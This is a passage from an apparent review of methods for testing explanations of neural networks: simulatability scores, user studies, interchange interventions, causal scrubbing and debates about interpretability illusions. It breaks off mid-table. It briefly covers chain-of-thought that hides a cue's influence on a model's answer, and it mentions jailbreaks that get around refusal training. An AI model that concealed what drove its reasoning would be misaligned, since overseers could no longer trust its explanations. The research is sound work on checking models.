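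Researchers can also use a direction to change a model's behaviour. A steering vector is usually the average difference between the model's activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, and adding it to the activations should push the model towards one side of the contrast. Tan, Chanin and colleagues found in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) that the effect varied greatly between inputs, even among prompts of the kind used to make the vector. Some of this variation came from irrelevant details, such as whether the desired answer was labelled A or B. Many vectors still worked when the researchers reworded the instructions, but the vectors for several concepts didn't. A vector can therefore work on average but have no effect, or the opposite effect, on some inputs.

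### Mechanisms that predicted behaviour on new inputs

Predictions based on a model's causal mechanisms can also hold up better on new kinds of input than predictions that ignore them. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests ways to predict from a model's activations whether its answer will be correct. It uses tasks for which researchers had evidence about the intermediate variables that the model uses. One method checks whether the model has computed those variables on a given input, and another predicts from their values. Both worked well on familiar inputs, but so could methods that ignored causal role. On shifted inputs, the two methods based on causal variables did better than the others.

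We would expect this if the ordinary methods had relied partly on accidental signals. A feature that merely accompanies correct answers may stop doing so when the inputs change, but a variable that the model's answer depends on should remain informative as long as the model solves the task in the same way. The advantage also requires that researchers have found the right variables.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues went further in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), because their analysis led them to a failure they had not been looking for. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. The model must track how many characters it has written since the last line break, and some attention heads help by attending to earlier line breaks. The researchers noticed that some of these heads also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in files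 that list changes to code.

If the model uses those heads to count, putting "@@" in the middle of an ordinary sentence should disrupt its estimate of where the line began. When researchers inserted the characters into prose, the model became worse at predicting the line break. The heads shifted some of their attention to "@@", as expected under this explanation, and "@@" hurt the predictions more than most other character pairs they tried. With only a table of the model's past line breaks, the researchers would have had no reason to try "@@".

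## Can someone who reads the explanation predict the model's answers to new questions?

Researchers used their account of the line-breaking heads to predict what "@@" would do in the middle of a sentence. Other explanations allow a similar test, in which a reader, either a person or another language model, studies the explanation and then predicts the explained model's answers. A model is simulatable to the extent that these predictions are correct. The reader of a neuron description instead predicts activations.

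In forward simulation, the reader sees an input and its explanation and predicts the model's output for that input. In counterfactual simulation, the reader also sees the model's output, then predicts the output for a changed input.

Suppose two people explain why the network that adds two digits outputs 5 for 7 and 8. One writes, "The combination of 7 and 8 makes it output 5." The other writes, "It adds the digits and keeps the last digit of the sum." Both explanations pass forward simulation, because readers of either will predict 5 for 7 and 8. If the researcher changes the 8 to a 9, readers of the second explanation will predict 6, but readers of the first have no basis for a prediction. The first explanation is a lookup table with one entry, and forward simulation can't reveal this because readers only have to predict that entry.

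### Explanations that give the answer away

The explanation "The combination of 7 and 8 makes it output 5" also leaks, meaning that a reader can get the output from the explanation without looking at the input. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, designed a score that limits the credit an explanation gets for leaking. Their reader was a language model that predicted another model's answers from the input and explanation together, from the input alone, and from the explanation alone. If the explanation alone was enough for a correct prediction, they counted it as leaking.

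Write aᵢ = 1 if the reader is right about case i with both the input and the explanation, and bᵢ = 1 if it is right with the input alone. Otherwise each is 0. The leakage-adjusted score is

LAS = ½ [ average of (aᵢ − bᵢ) over leaking cases + average of (aᵢ − bᵢ) over the rest ].

For example, suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak. On those 80 cases, the reader is right 60 times without the explanation and 80 times with it, a gain of 0.25. On the other 20, the reader is right 10 times without it and 8 times with it, a loss of 0.10. Overall accuracy rises 18 points, from 70% to 88%, but the adjusted score is only (0.25 − 0.10)/2 = 0.075, or 7.5 points.

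On common-sense questions, adjusting for leakage reversed the ranking of one model's explanations and people's explanations. Before the adjustment, the reader could predict the model's answers from its explanations 92.3% of the time and people's answers from theirs 90.1% of the time. After it, the model's explanations scored −1.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, and people's scored 14.7. Paid raters didn't correct for leakage themselves. The best predictor of their ratings was whether the explanation gave the answer away.

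Hase and colleagues don't consider leakage a fault, because a good reason often implies its conclusion. By their measure, human explanations leaked about 85% of the time on the common-sense questions and about 97% on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Half of the score for human explanations on the second task therefore depends on about 3% of the cases. The score also covers only the inputs the explanations were written for, so it can't show whether an explanation applies to other inputs.

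### A user study with a baseline

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked people to predict a model's outputs only for inputs other than the ones explained. Thirty-two undergraduates took 39 tests and made 2,166 predictions about small networks. Some networks classified film reviews as positive or negative, and others predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

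Each test covered LIME or one of four other kinds of explanation. Anchor gives a condition, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the network nearly always produces the same output. The decision-boundary method changes the input step by step until the output flips. The prototype method shows the most similar example from a set that the network uses for comparison. The composite combines these three with LIME.

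In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the network's outputs and predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the outputs for altered inputs, first without and then with explanations of the original outputs. Hase and Bansal chose inputs so that the network was wrong half the time and an alteration changed its output half the time. Participants therefore couldn't do well by giving the true answer or by assuming that the output would stay the same.

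The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after participants saw the explanations. The first two result columns and the last two divide the same predictions in different ways.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Census records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
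| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two results in bold were statistically significant at the 5% level. With 20 comparisons, we would expect about one to pass by chance. The margins of error were roughly 8 to 13 points either way, so the other methods may have modest benefits that the study was too small to detect. Participants' ratings of the explanations didn't predict whether they would answer correctly.

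One failure resembles the explanation of 7 and 8. The network rated a review positive, and Anchor gave the presence of the word "bittersweet" as the condition. The altered review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and made two other changes, and the network rated it negative. Anchor's condition covers only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it can't be used to predict the rating of the altered review.

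### Follow-up questions for a model's own explanations

Language models can also explain their own answers. GPT-4 once answered that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, turned this kind of check into a procedure:

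1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read the explanation and write follow-up questions that it seems to settle.
3. A reader decides which answer, if any, the explanation implies for each follow-up. The reader may use common sense to fill gaps but must otherwise stick to the explanation.
4. The researchers discard follow-ups for which it implies no answer, and put the rest to the model.

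Precision is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gives the answer the reader inferred. Generality is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of those questions, so it is higher when an explanation lets the reader infer answers to more varied questions.

Suppose a model's explanation for why eagles can fly is "all birds can fly". The follow-up questions are "Can penguins fly?", "Can sparrows fly?", "Can owls fly at night?" and "Can bats fly?" The last doesn't count, because the explanation covers only birds. The reader expects "yes" to the other three. If the model's answers are "no" for penguins and "yes" for sparrows and owls, precision, the share of correct predictions, is 2/3.

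One of the similarity measures divides the number of words two questions share by the number of distinct words in the pair, ignoring common words such as "can" and "at". The penguin and sparrow questions share one of their three distinct words ("fly"), and the owl question shares one of four with each of them. The average of 1/3, 1/4 and 1/4 is about 0.28, so generality, which is one minus this average, is 0.72.

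If the explanation had been "eagles can fly", the follow-ups might be "Can bald eagles fly?" and "Can golden eagles fly?" The model would probably answer "yes" to both, for a precision of 1. But the questions share two of their four distinct content words, so generality is only 0.5. Scoring by precision alone would favour this explanation, even though it hardly goes beyond its own case.

In 2023, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of 77% to 84% on yes/no questions that require multi-step reasoning. On a task of choosing the reply that people preferred, precision was 85% to 93% with GPT-4 as the reader. Reasoning that the model wrote before its answer was no more precise than a justification it wrote afterwards.

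An explanation's precision was almost uncorrelated with how convincing people found it (0.012, compared with a correlation of 0.388 between different raters' judgements of the same explanations). Chen and colleagues concluded that training models to write explanations people approve of may not make those explanations more precise.

### What the reader already knows

A reader may predict well without any help from the explanation. Someone who assumes that GPT-4 answers questions about birds correctly will predict "yes" for sparrows regardless of the explanation. Chen and colleagues measured precision only for readers who had the explanation, so their figures don't show how much it helped. The score can also fall because a question requires knowledge that the explanation doesn't provide. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) describe a model that compares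 weights to conclude that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, the reader has to know what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill, which isn't in the explanation.

The usual reply is to have readers also predict without the explanation, and to credit the explanation only with the difference in accuracy. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, did this with 28 people and GPT-4's explanations, using the same yes/no questions as the 2023 study. With the explanations, accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. On follow-up questions that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote, as in the 2023 procedure, accuracy changed by −2 and +1 percentage points, respectively.

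When the readers were language models, the gains were much larger, about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one, which had less room to improve. The models could decline to guess when an answer didn't seem to follow, so part of the gain may come from guessing more often.

Mayne and colleagues carried out a broader test, with 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions. Most of the questions came from real records, such as descriptions of heart patients, and the two in a pair differed in at most two attributes. Five language models served as readers. Since a high baseline leaves little room for improvement, the researchers divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

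normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the normalized gain is 30%, because accuracy rose by 6 of a possible 20 percentage points. The 18 models had normalized gains between 11% and 37%, or 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. The explanations helped much more on diabetes records (43%) than on moral dilemmas (6%).

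Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

An explanation can improve predictions over a no-explanation baseline without containing information about the particular model that gave it. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The normalized gain fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, from 30–36% to 28–33%. The model's own explanations were consistently better, but those from other models provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit.

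Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found a larger gap on questions about Wikipedia passages. They gave a language model one of several kinds of explanation and measured how much better it predicted another model's exact answer to a different question about the same passage. Step-by-step reasoning added 18 to 24 points, the most influential sentence of the passage added 10 to 17, a justification written after the answer added 3 to 4, and the most influential word added almost nothing.

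Using Llama 3's reasoning to predict other models instead of Llama 3 itself reduced the gain from 24 points to 18, so about three quarters of the gain came from information about the passage or the task. In one case, the reasoning included the fact that the passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine but not an Office of Eastern Medicine. This helped the reader predict that the model would decline to say when the Eastern office was founded, but it would help predict the answer of any model that reads carefully.

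### Training for predictability

Researchers can also train models on a score for how well their explanations support predictions. Hase and colleagues tried this in 2020 with little success. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did much better in one setting. They added cues to questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours answer B, and asked a reader to predict what the model would answer without the cue. Training rewarded reasoning that helped the reader predict correctly. When the reasoning failed, the model rewrote it to include the cue's influence and was then trained on the new version.

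The reader's score was the geometric mean of two rates: how often it recognized that a cue had changed the answer, and how often it recognized that a cue hadn't. With gpt-oss-120b, this score rose by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On one of them, the reader caught only 12% of the changed answers before training. After training it caught 87%, with false alarms in under 3% of the cases where the cue had no effect.

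On more varied follow-up questions, training raised accuracy by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, a reader who saw only the model's answers improved as well, so even that gain came from the model becoming more consistent, not from its reasoning. Training on cues didn't carry over to the varied questions, and it hardly helped with cues against an answer rather than for one. The large gains therefore seem to reflect the fairly narrow skill of admitting the influence of a suggested answer.

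Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for behaviour that nobody had planted. An AI agent searched a model's responses for surprises, edited the prompts and measured how often each surprise recurred. Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The model seems to have relied on the names instead of following the arithmetic.

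The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether particular edits would change the behaviour. It could read the conversation and, in some runs, use one of three tools for reading the model's activations: a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder, or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. None of the tools improved its predictions or those of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected the two. When an edit did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output identified that part of the prompt as the cause in only 0.6% of cases.

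Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict the effects of edits on their own behaviour. The models became about as accurate as Opus 4.8, which made its predictions by reading the conversation. But a different model trained on the same data predicted those effects equally well, so there was no sign that a model draws on private knowledge of itself. This seems to conflict with the advantage of a few points that Mayne's group found for a model's own explanations, but the outsiders in that comparison knew only the model's answer to one question. An outsider with many examples of the model's behaviour may be able to close the gap.

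Models trained to write full explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because the models' confident, specific claims about edits were often wrong.

### Giving one model's reasoning to another

*Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?* (Pal, Bau and Singh, 2026) tested whether one model's written reasoning leads other models to the same answer. The study used five open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. One model reasoned about a problem, a separate model deleted any explicit statement of the answer from the reasoning, and the others received the remaining text in place of their own reasoning.

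Sharing the reasoning raised agreement between models from 25% to 66% on problems that require calculating a medical value from a patient's notes. When the researchers assembled the text sentence by sentence from several models, agreement rose from 54% to 62% on a task of working out an instruction from examples.

The models also agreed on more wrong answers. On the medical problems, gpt-oss-20b was right 43% of the time with its own reasoning but only 24% with reasoning from the smallest model. Further training of another small model raised the agreement its reasoning produced from 11% to 39%, but the models that received this reasoning were no more accurate.

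These results show that the text can influence whoever reads it. They give little evidence about how the first model reached its answer, which Pal and colleagues treat as a separate question. The second model works on the same problem as the first, so the test is closer to forward simulation than to counterfactual simulation. Deleting the answer removes the most obvious leak, but if the text still ends in "2 + 1 + 1", the second model has very little left to work out.

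Even without a leak, the first model could have used a different method from the one it wrote down. Suppose it memorized during training that a certain patient's risk score is 4, but writes out the standard rule for calculating it. A second model that follows that rule will also get 4, although the first never used the rule. Conversely, if a model adds numbers by manipulating points on a helix, a true account of those steps might not help another model do the sum.

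## Do interventions show that the mechanism is real?

If a model writes out the correct rule for a patient's risk score but gets its answers another way, researchers can't tell from the answers alone. They can find out by intervening, which means changing an intermediate result inside the network and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies. The explanation then has to be right about runs that would never occur without the intervention, as well as about ordinary inputs and outputs.

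### An interchange worked by hand

In the earlier task (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄), each x is 0 or 1, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. The stepwise algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results.

The following network is a simplified version of one that Geiger and colleagues wrote by hand. Its first layer has four neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

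The sum h₁ + h₂ is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it differs, and h₃ + h₄ encodes the second pair the same way. The rest of the network computes the difference between the two sums and outputs "yes" if it is 0.

The hypothesis is that h₁ and h₂ together hold the result of the first comparison. To test it with an interchange intervention, a researcher runs the network on a base input but sets h₁ and h₂ to the values they take on a source input.

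| Run | First pair | Second pair | h₁, h₂ | h₃, h₄ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0, 0, 1, 0) | matches | differs | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | no |
| Source (1, 0, 1, 1) | differs | matches | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | no |
| Base with h₁ and h₂ from the source | differs | differs | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | yes |

Neither pair matches in the mixed run, so the algorithm predicts "yes", and the network also outputs "yes". Both original inputs give "no", so a network that repeated one of the original answers would have output "no".

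Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts, and here it is 100%. If the researcher had claimed that h₁ alone holds the first comparison, the accuracy over all possible swaps would be about 66%, which is poor given that guessing would get 50%.

The theory behind this measure is causal abstraction. Write i for an intervention on the network, ω(i) for the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, and τ for the map that translates the network's states into the algorithm's. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

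τ(state of the network after i) = state of the algorithm after ω(i)

for every intervention that the researcher allows. Interchange-intervention accuracy measures how often the two sides agree on the final output.

### Learning where a network stores a variable

Trained networks seldom keep a variable in neurons of its own. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that computes "x₁ and x₂":

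h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂, h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. Suppose a researcher wants to replace the value of x₁ in the base input (0, 1) with its value from the source input (1, 1). The answer should become "true". But swapping in the source's h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still answers "false".

The network keeps x₁ and x₂ separate, but not in individual neurons. Its activations are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If the researcher rotates them back, the first coordinate is x₁. Swapping that coordinate and rotating forward again gives 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, so the network outputs "true".

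In larger networks nobody knows the right rotation beforehand. Distributed alignment search learns it from data while leaving the network's weights unchanged:

1. Run the network on a base and a source, and rotate the activations of one layer in both runs.
2. Copy some of the rotated coordinates from the source into the base.
3. Rotate back and let the network finish its computation.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction, and adjust the rotation to bring the two closer.

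The group applied this to a three-layer network that had learned the equality task with random vectors as the objects. In the first layer, a rotation reached 100% accuracy, while the best alignments with whole neurons reached 60% to 73%. An algorithm whose only intermediate variable is the first object got no higher than 55% in any layer, although it also gives the right answer to every input. The method can therefore reject an algorithm that no test of outputs could reject. However, the researchers measured these accuracies on the same interventions they used to fit the rotations, so the results can't rule out overfitting.

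Even 100% accuracy can leave it unclear what a variable represents. The researchers also studied BERT on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". They found coordinates that behaved perfectly as a variable for whether one word entails the other. When they divided those coordinates further, one part behaved almost perfectly as the identity of the first word. BERT had apparently stored the two words there instead of the relation between them. The same attempt on the equality network reached only about 50%, which suggests that it had stored whether the objects match rather than the objects themselves.

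### Swaps that should change nothing

Causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests a hypothesis by swapping values inside the network in ways that should not change its output. If h₁ and h₂ carry only the result of the first comparison, a researcher can take their values from any input that gives the same result. For the base input (0, 0, 1, 0), they could come from (1, 1, 0, 0), whose first pair also matches. Parts of the network that are irrelevant under the hypothesis can take their values from any input. The researcher makes all these replacements together and measures how much of its performance the network keeps.

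These swaps can expose something that a hypothesis leaves out. Suppose the hypothesis is that h₁ alone shows whether the first pair differs. Then swapping h₁ between the inputs (0, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0) should not change the answer, because the first pair differs in both. But copying h₁ from the second input into the first makes both h₁ and h₂ equal to 1. Their sum is 2, which no real input produces, and the answer wrongly changes from "yes" to "no". Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's test with mixed places and objects followed the same logic.

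A lookup table can pass causal scrubbing. If a hypothesis treats every input as different, it allows each input to be swapped only with itself, so performance doesn't change. Unchanged performance is therefore informative only if we also know how many swaps the hypothesis allowed and how varied they were.

### With a free choice of map, every algorithm fits

Distributed alignment search originally allowed only rotations and similar linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, considered what happens if researchers may use any reversible map from a layer's activations to new coordinates. They proved that any algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with any network that solves the task, under five assumptions:

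1. One could list all possible inputs, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. For each layer and each possible output, some setting of the layer's activations produces that output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
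5. The network gives the right answer to every input.

The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter et al. proved that the second holds with probability 1 for transformers with random weights, if the weights and activations have unlimited precision. The third can fail in language models because the last layer may be too narrow to make every word the top prediction, but this seems rare.

The equality task can illustrate the idea of the proof if we use a network in which all sixteen inputs produce different activations. The hand-written network violates the second assumption because (0, 0) and (1, 1) give the same values of h₁ and h₂. We can number the inputs from 0 to 15 by reading them as binary numbers, so the base (0, 0, 1, 0) is 2 and the source (1, 0, 1, 1) is 11.

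The map gives the activations for input k the coordinates (k, k, …, k). Each coordinate then identifies the whole input, so it determines the value of any variable in any algorithm. To swap the first comparison, the researcher copies the first coordinate from the source (input 11) into the base (input 2) and gets (11, 2, …, 2). No input produces this combination, so the map can send it back to any unused activation. The map sends it to one that makes the network answer "yes", which is the algorithm's answer when the first comparison comes from input 11 and the second from input 2. There are 16 × 15 = 240 such mixtures, and the map handles each the same way.

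Someone can fill in the map's 240 entries with a different algorithm's answers, and the map will fit equally well. The map is a lookup table for interventions, and Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as a form of extreme overfitting. A perfect score with such a map is no evidence of which steps the network takes.

### Maps that found algorithms in random networks

The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained small reversible neural networks as maps and tested them on held-out interventions.

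On the equality task, rotations worked well in early layers and poorly in the third, as in the 2023 experiments, but nonlinear maps worked almost perfectly in every layer. The apparent finding about where the network stores its comparisons therefore depended on the choice of map. With the most complex maps, accuracy was over 80% even when the network had random weights.

They also built networks whose algorithm they knew. The task was to compute

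((x₁ = x₂) and (x₃ = x₄)) or ((x₃ = x₄) and (x₅ = x₆)).

An algorithm can compute the two "and" expressions first, or it can check x₃ = x₄ separately and combine the result with "x₁ = x₂ or x₅ = x₆". Sutter's group trained one network to use the first algorithm. At the layer where they had built in the two "and" expressions, rotations gave an accuracy of about 100% for the first algorithm and 75% for the second. When they trained a network to use the second algorithm, rotations gave about 100% for the second and 65% for the first. More powerful, nonlinear maps almost eliminated the difference in both cases, so researchers could identify the algorithm they had built in from the accuracy of rotations but not from that of nonlinear maps.

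The largest experiments used four Pythia language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, on indirect object identification. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the repeated name is the first or the second of the two. Only the two larger models learned the task, but the nonlinear maps achieved near-perfect accuracy on all four while the models' weights were still random. The largest model began to master the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the start, whereas the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

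The random models can't have contained the algorithm, so the map must have supplied it. A sufficiently powerful map could extract the names and their order from the activations, compute the answer, and insert activations that produce it. How well this works in a test depends on what is new in that test.

| What is new in the test | What a high accuracy rules out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Only that the map is too weak to fit the interventions | Over 99% with 1,000 interventions, for the algorithm that stores the first object |
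| Sentences, but not names | A table of individual sentences | Near-perfect on Pythia with random weights |
| Names | A map that works only for particular names | Low on the random 410-million-parameter model, perfect on the trained one |

The result in the first row comes from the trained equality network. When Sutter and colleagues fitted the same kind of map to 1.28 million interventions, its accuracy never exceeded 55%, even on those interventions. Evidently the first map had memorized its 1,000 interventions, and a map of this kind lacks the capacity to memorize 1.28 million.

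Testing with new names is the most useful of the three splits because it separated the trained model from the random one. On the trained model, a linear map also did fairly well with new names, which suggests that the model treats names alike in some way that the map could use. But this result comes from only one model size, and new names don't always reveal when a map computes the answer itself. On the equality task, every object in the test is a new random vector, and the maps still reached over 80% on a random network. The new names also appear in the same sentence pattern as the old ones, so the split can't show whether the algorithm holds for other kinds of sentences.

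Sutter's group recommends linear maps when researchers have reason to believe that the network stores the relevant variables linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and the group knows of no principled way to set the balance. The group leans towards linear maps because their accuracy closely matched the model's performance, but says it can't justify this intuition formally. Linear maps, too, were sometimes more accurate than the model was on the task itself.

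### A patch that works through an unused pathway

Some problems remain even when researchers use only linear maps. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a linear intervention can produce the expected output through a part of the network that normally does nothing.

To patch along a direction v of length 1, a researcher measures how far the source and base activations extend along v, and moves the base activations by the difference:

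patched = base + (p_source − p_base) v

Their toy network takes a number x and has three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x). Its output is 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃, which equals x. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so only the third passes x to the output.

Suppose the base is x = 1, the source is x = 5, and the researcher patches along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, which is (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output changes from 1 to 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The unit that actually carries x to the output, h₃, is still 1, so the direction only appears to store x. The patch changed the output by taking the difference between the source and base values of h₁, which doesn't affect the output, and adding part of it to h₂, which does.

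Held-out inputs can't expose this error, because the patch gives the right output for every pair of numbers. The explanation hasn't memorized anything, but it describes the wrong pathway. A second intervention, holding h₂ at 0, can reveal the error. The unpatched network then still copies every input correctly, but the patched network has the hidden units (3, 0, 1) and outputs 1. The patch therefore depends on a unit that the unpatched network doesn't need.

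Makelov and colleagues report the same effect in real language models. In GPT-2, they found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the position of the names in the indirect-object task, although earlier work had found that the layer contributes very little to the task. They also link the effect to methods that edit a model's factual knowledge by slightly changing its weights. Such an edit can work by activating an unused pathway, which would explain why edits succeed even at places where the model doesn't seem to store the fact. They still see a use for patching. With the same method, they found a direction for name position in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to, and further experiments supported its role in the model's computation.

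Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept the algebra but object to calling the effect an illusion. Makelov's group diagnosed it by removing the part of a direction that has no effect on later computation and checking whether the patch still worked. Wu's group applied this test to h₃, the unit that carries x in the toy network. The remaining part of its direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along it changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5. By this test, the correct explanation would also count as an illusion.

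However, the objection depends on the length of the remaining part. Makelov's group rescaled it to length 1, which Wu and colleagues expected to make the problem worse. But the rescaled patch gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5. The output is also 5 if we start from the misleading direction, because only one direction in this network affects the output. So with or without rescaling, the check can't distinguish the two explanations here in the way Makelov's group would need.

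The reply has a stronger case on the language models. In the disputed MLP layers, patching changed the answer as predicted in only 0% to 4.2% of cases, against about 70% in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues had relied more on how far the patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, a measure that can be large even when no answer changes. For example, lowering the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the preference, but the model still chooses that name. Wu and colleagues therefore regard the low accuracies as a failure to find the variable rather than a convincing false discovery.

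They also point out that the experiment on factual recall fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. A direction can make the model output "Paris" instead of "Rome" for the Colosseum just by carrying over the answer from the prompt about the Eiffel Tower. It needn't represent location, and it would probably fail for other landmarks. This would clearly be a memorizing explanation, and the remedy is to fit the direction to many facts and test it on others.

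Much of the remaining disagreement is about what an intervention should establish. Wu's group considers an unused pathway a real fact about the network and expects such pathways to be common. Makelov's group wants to know what the network does when nobody intervenes. A successful patch shows that a direction can control the output, but showing that the network ordinarily uses that direction takes further evidence, such as the effect of disabling the pathway.

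### Could a rock run a program?

Philosophers worried about overly flexible maps long before researchers applied them to neural networks. In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that almost any physical system can count as running any program if we can choose how to label its states. Suppose a rock goes through four states as it warms in the sun, and a program goes through the states A, B, A, B. If we label the rock's first and third states "A" and the other two "B", the rock counts as having run the program.

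David Chalmers answered that a physical system runs a program only if each component of the program's state corresponds to its own part of the system. Those parts must also affect one another as the components do, including in situations that never arise. The labels for the rock fail this requirement because they cover only what happened.

In their 2025 paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues treat Sutter's theorem as a stronger version of Putnam's argument. The kind of map that Sutter's group constructs gives each variable its own coordinate, and every permitted intervention has the right effect. It therefore seems to meet the causal demands that philosophers introduced to block Putnam's argument.

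Their one-shot circuit for the equality task shows how this can happen. Its check of the first pair, D₁, plays no part in its final answer, D₂. The circuit never computes the second comparison, but we can define one as "D₁ and D₂ agree". On every input, this new variable is true exactly when the second pair matches. With it, the one-shot circuit implements the stepwise algorithm. However, setting the first comparison to "differs" then requires a strange intervention, in which we change D₁ and also rewire D₂ to output the opposite of the second comparison.

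Geiger and colleagues accept that, with unrestricted maps, such a network implements the algorithm. Anyone who has the map can control the network through the algorithm's variables, and they think this is enough for a minimal definition of implementation. But they deny that every true statement about implementation is a good explanation. We see only a small sample of what a system does, and we usually want to predict what it will do on other inputs or after further training. They propose judging a map by whether it helps with those predictions.

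They give the example of a child who can tell whether two shapes stand in the same relation as two faces. If the child does this by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, we would expect the child to succeed with arrows too, provided the child can tell up from down. If the child fails, the variable we called "sameness" covers at most a limited range of objects. Similarly, Sutter's lookup table has no entries for new inputs, while a map that follows how the network stores information may cover them. Huang, Tao and colleagues located causal variables with linear maps and made better predictions on shifted inputs, which is some evidence for this.

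The proposal is an incomplete reply to Sutter and colleagues. Geiger's group stresses that the reversible networks couldn't learn the required map, but this was mainly true for the algorithm that stores the first object. For other algorithms, learned maps did well on held-out interventions in random networks. The proposal also gives no general rule for choosing maps, and Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions to vary between systems and tasks. In 2025 they knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly, which is a reason to try linear maps first. Predictions must also cover more than the interventions that the map was designed for. The misleading patch in Makelov's toy network works on every input and fails only when h₂ is disabled.

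### From an intervention to a general claim

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that researchers often draw stronger conclusions than their evidence allows. They classify claims with Judea Pearl's causal ladder, whose three levels concern correlations, the effects of interventions, and what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Their main example is a model that refuses harmful requests unless a user gets around its training with a prompt known as a jailbreak.

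| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Activations in a layer predict refusal | A probe can read refusal from this layer | The layer computes refusal |
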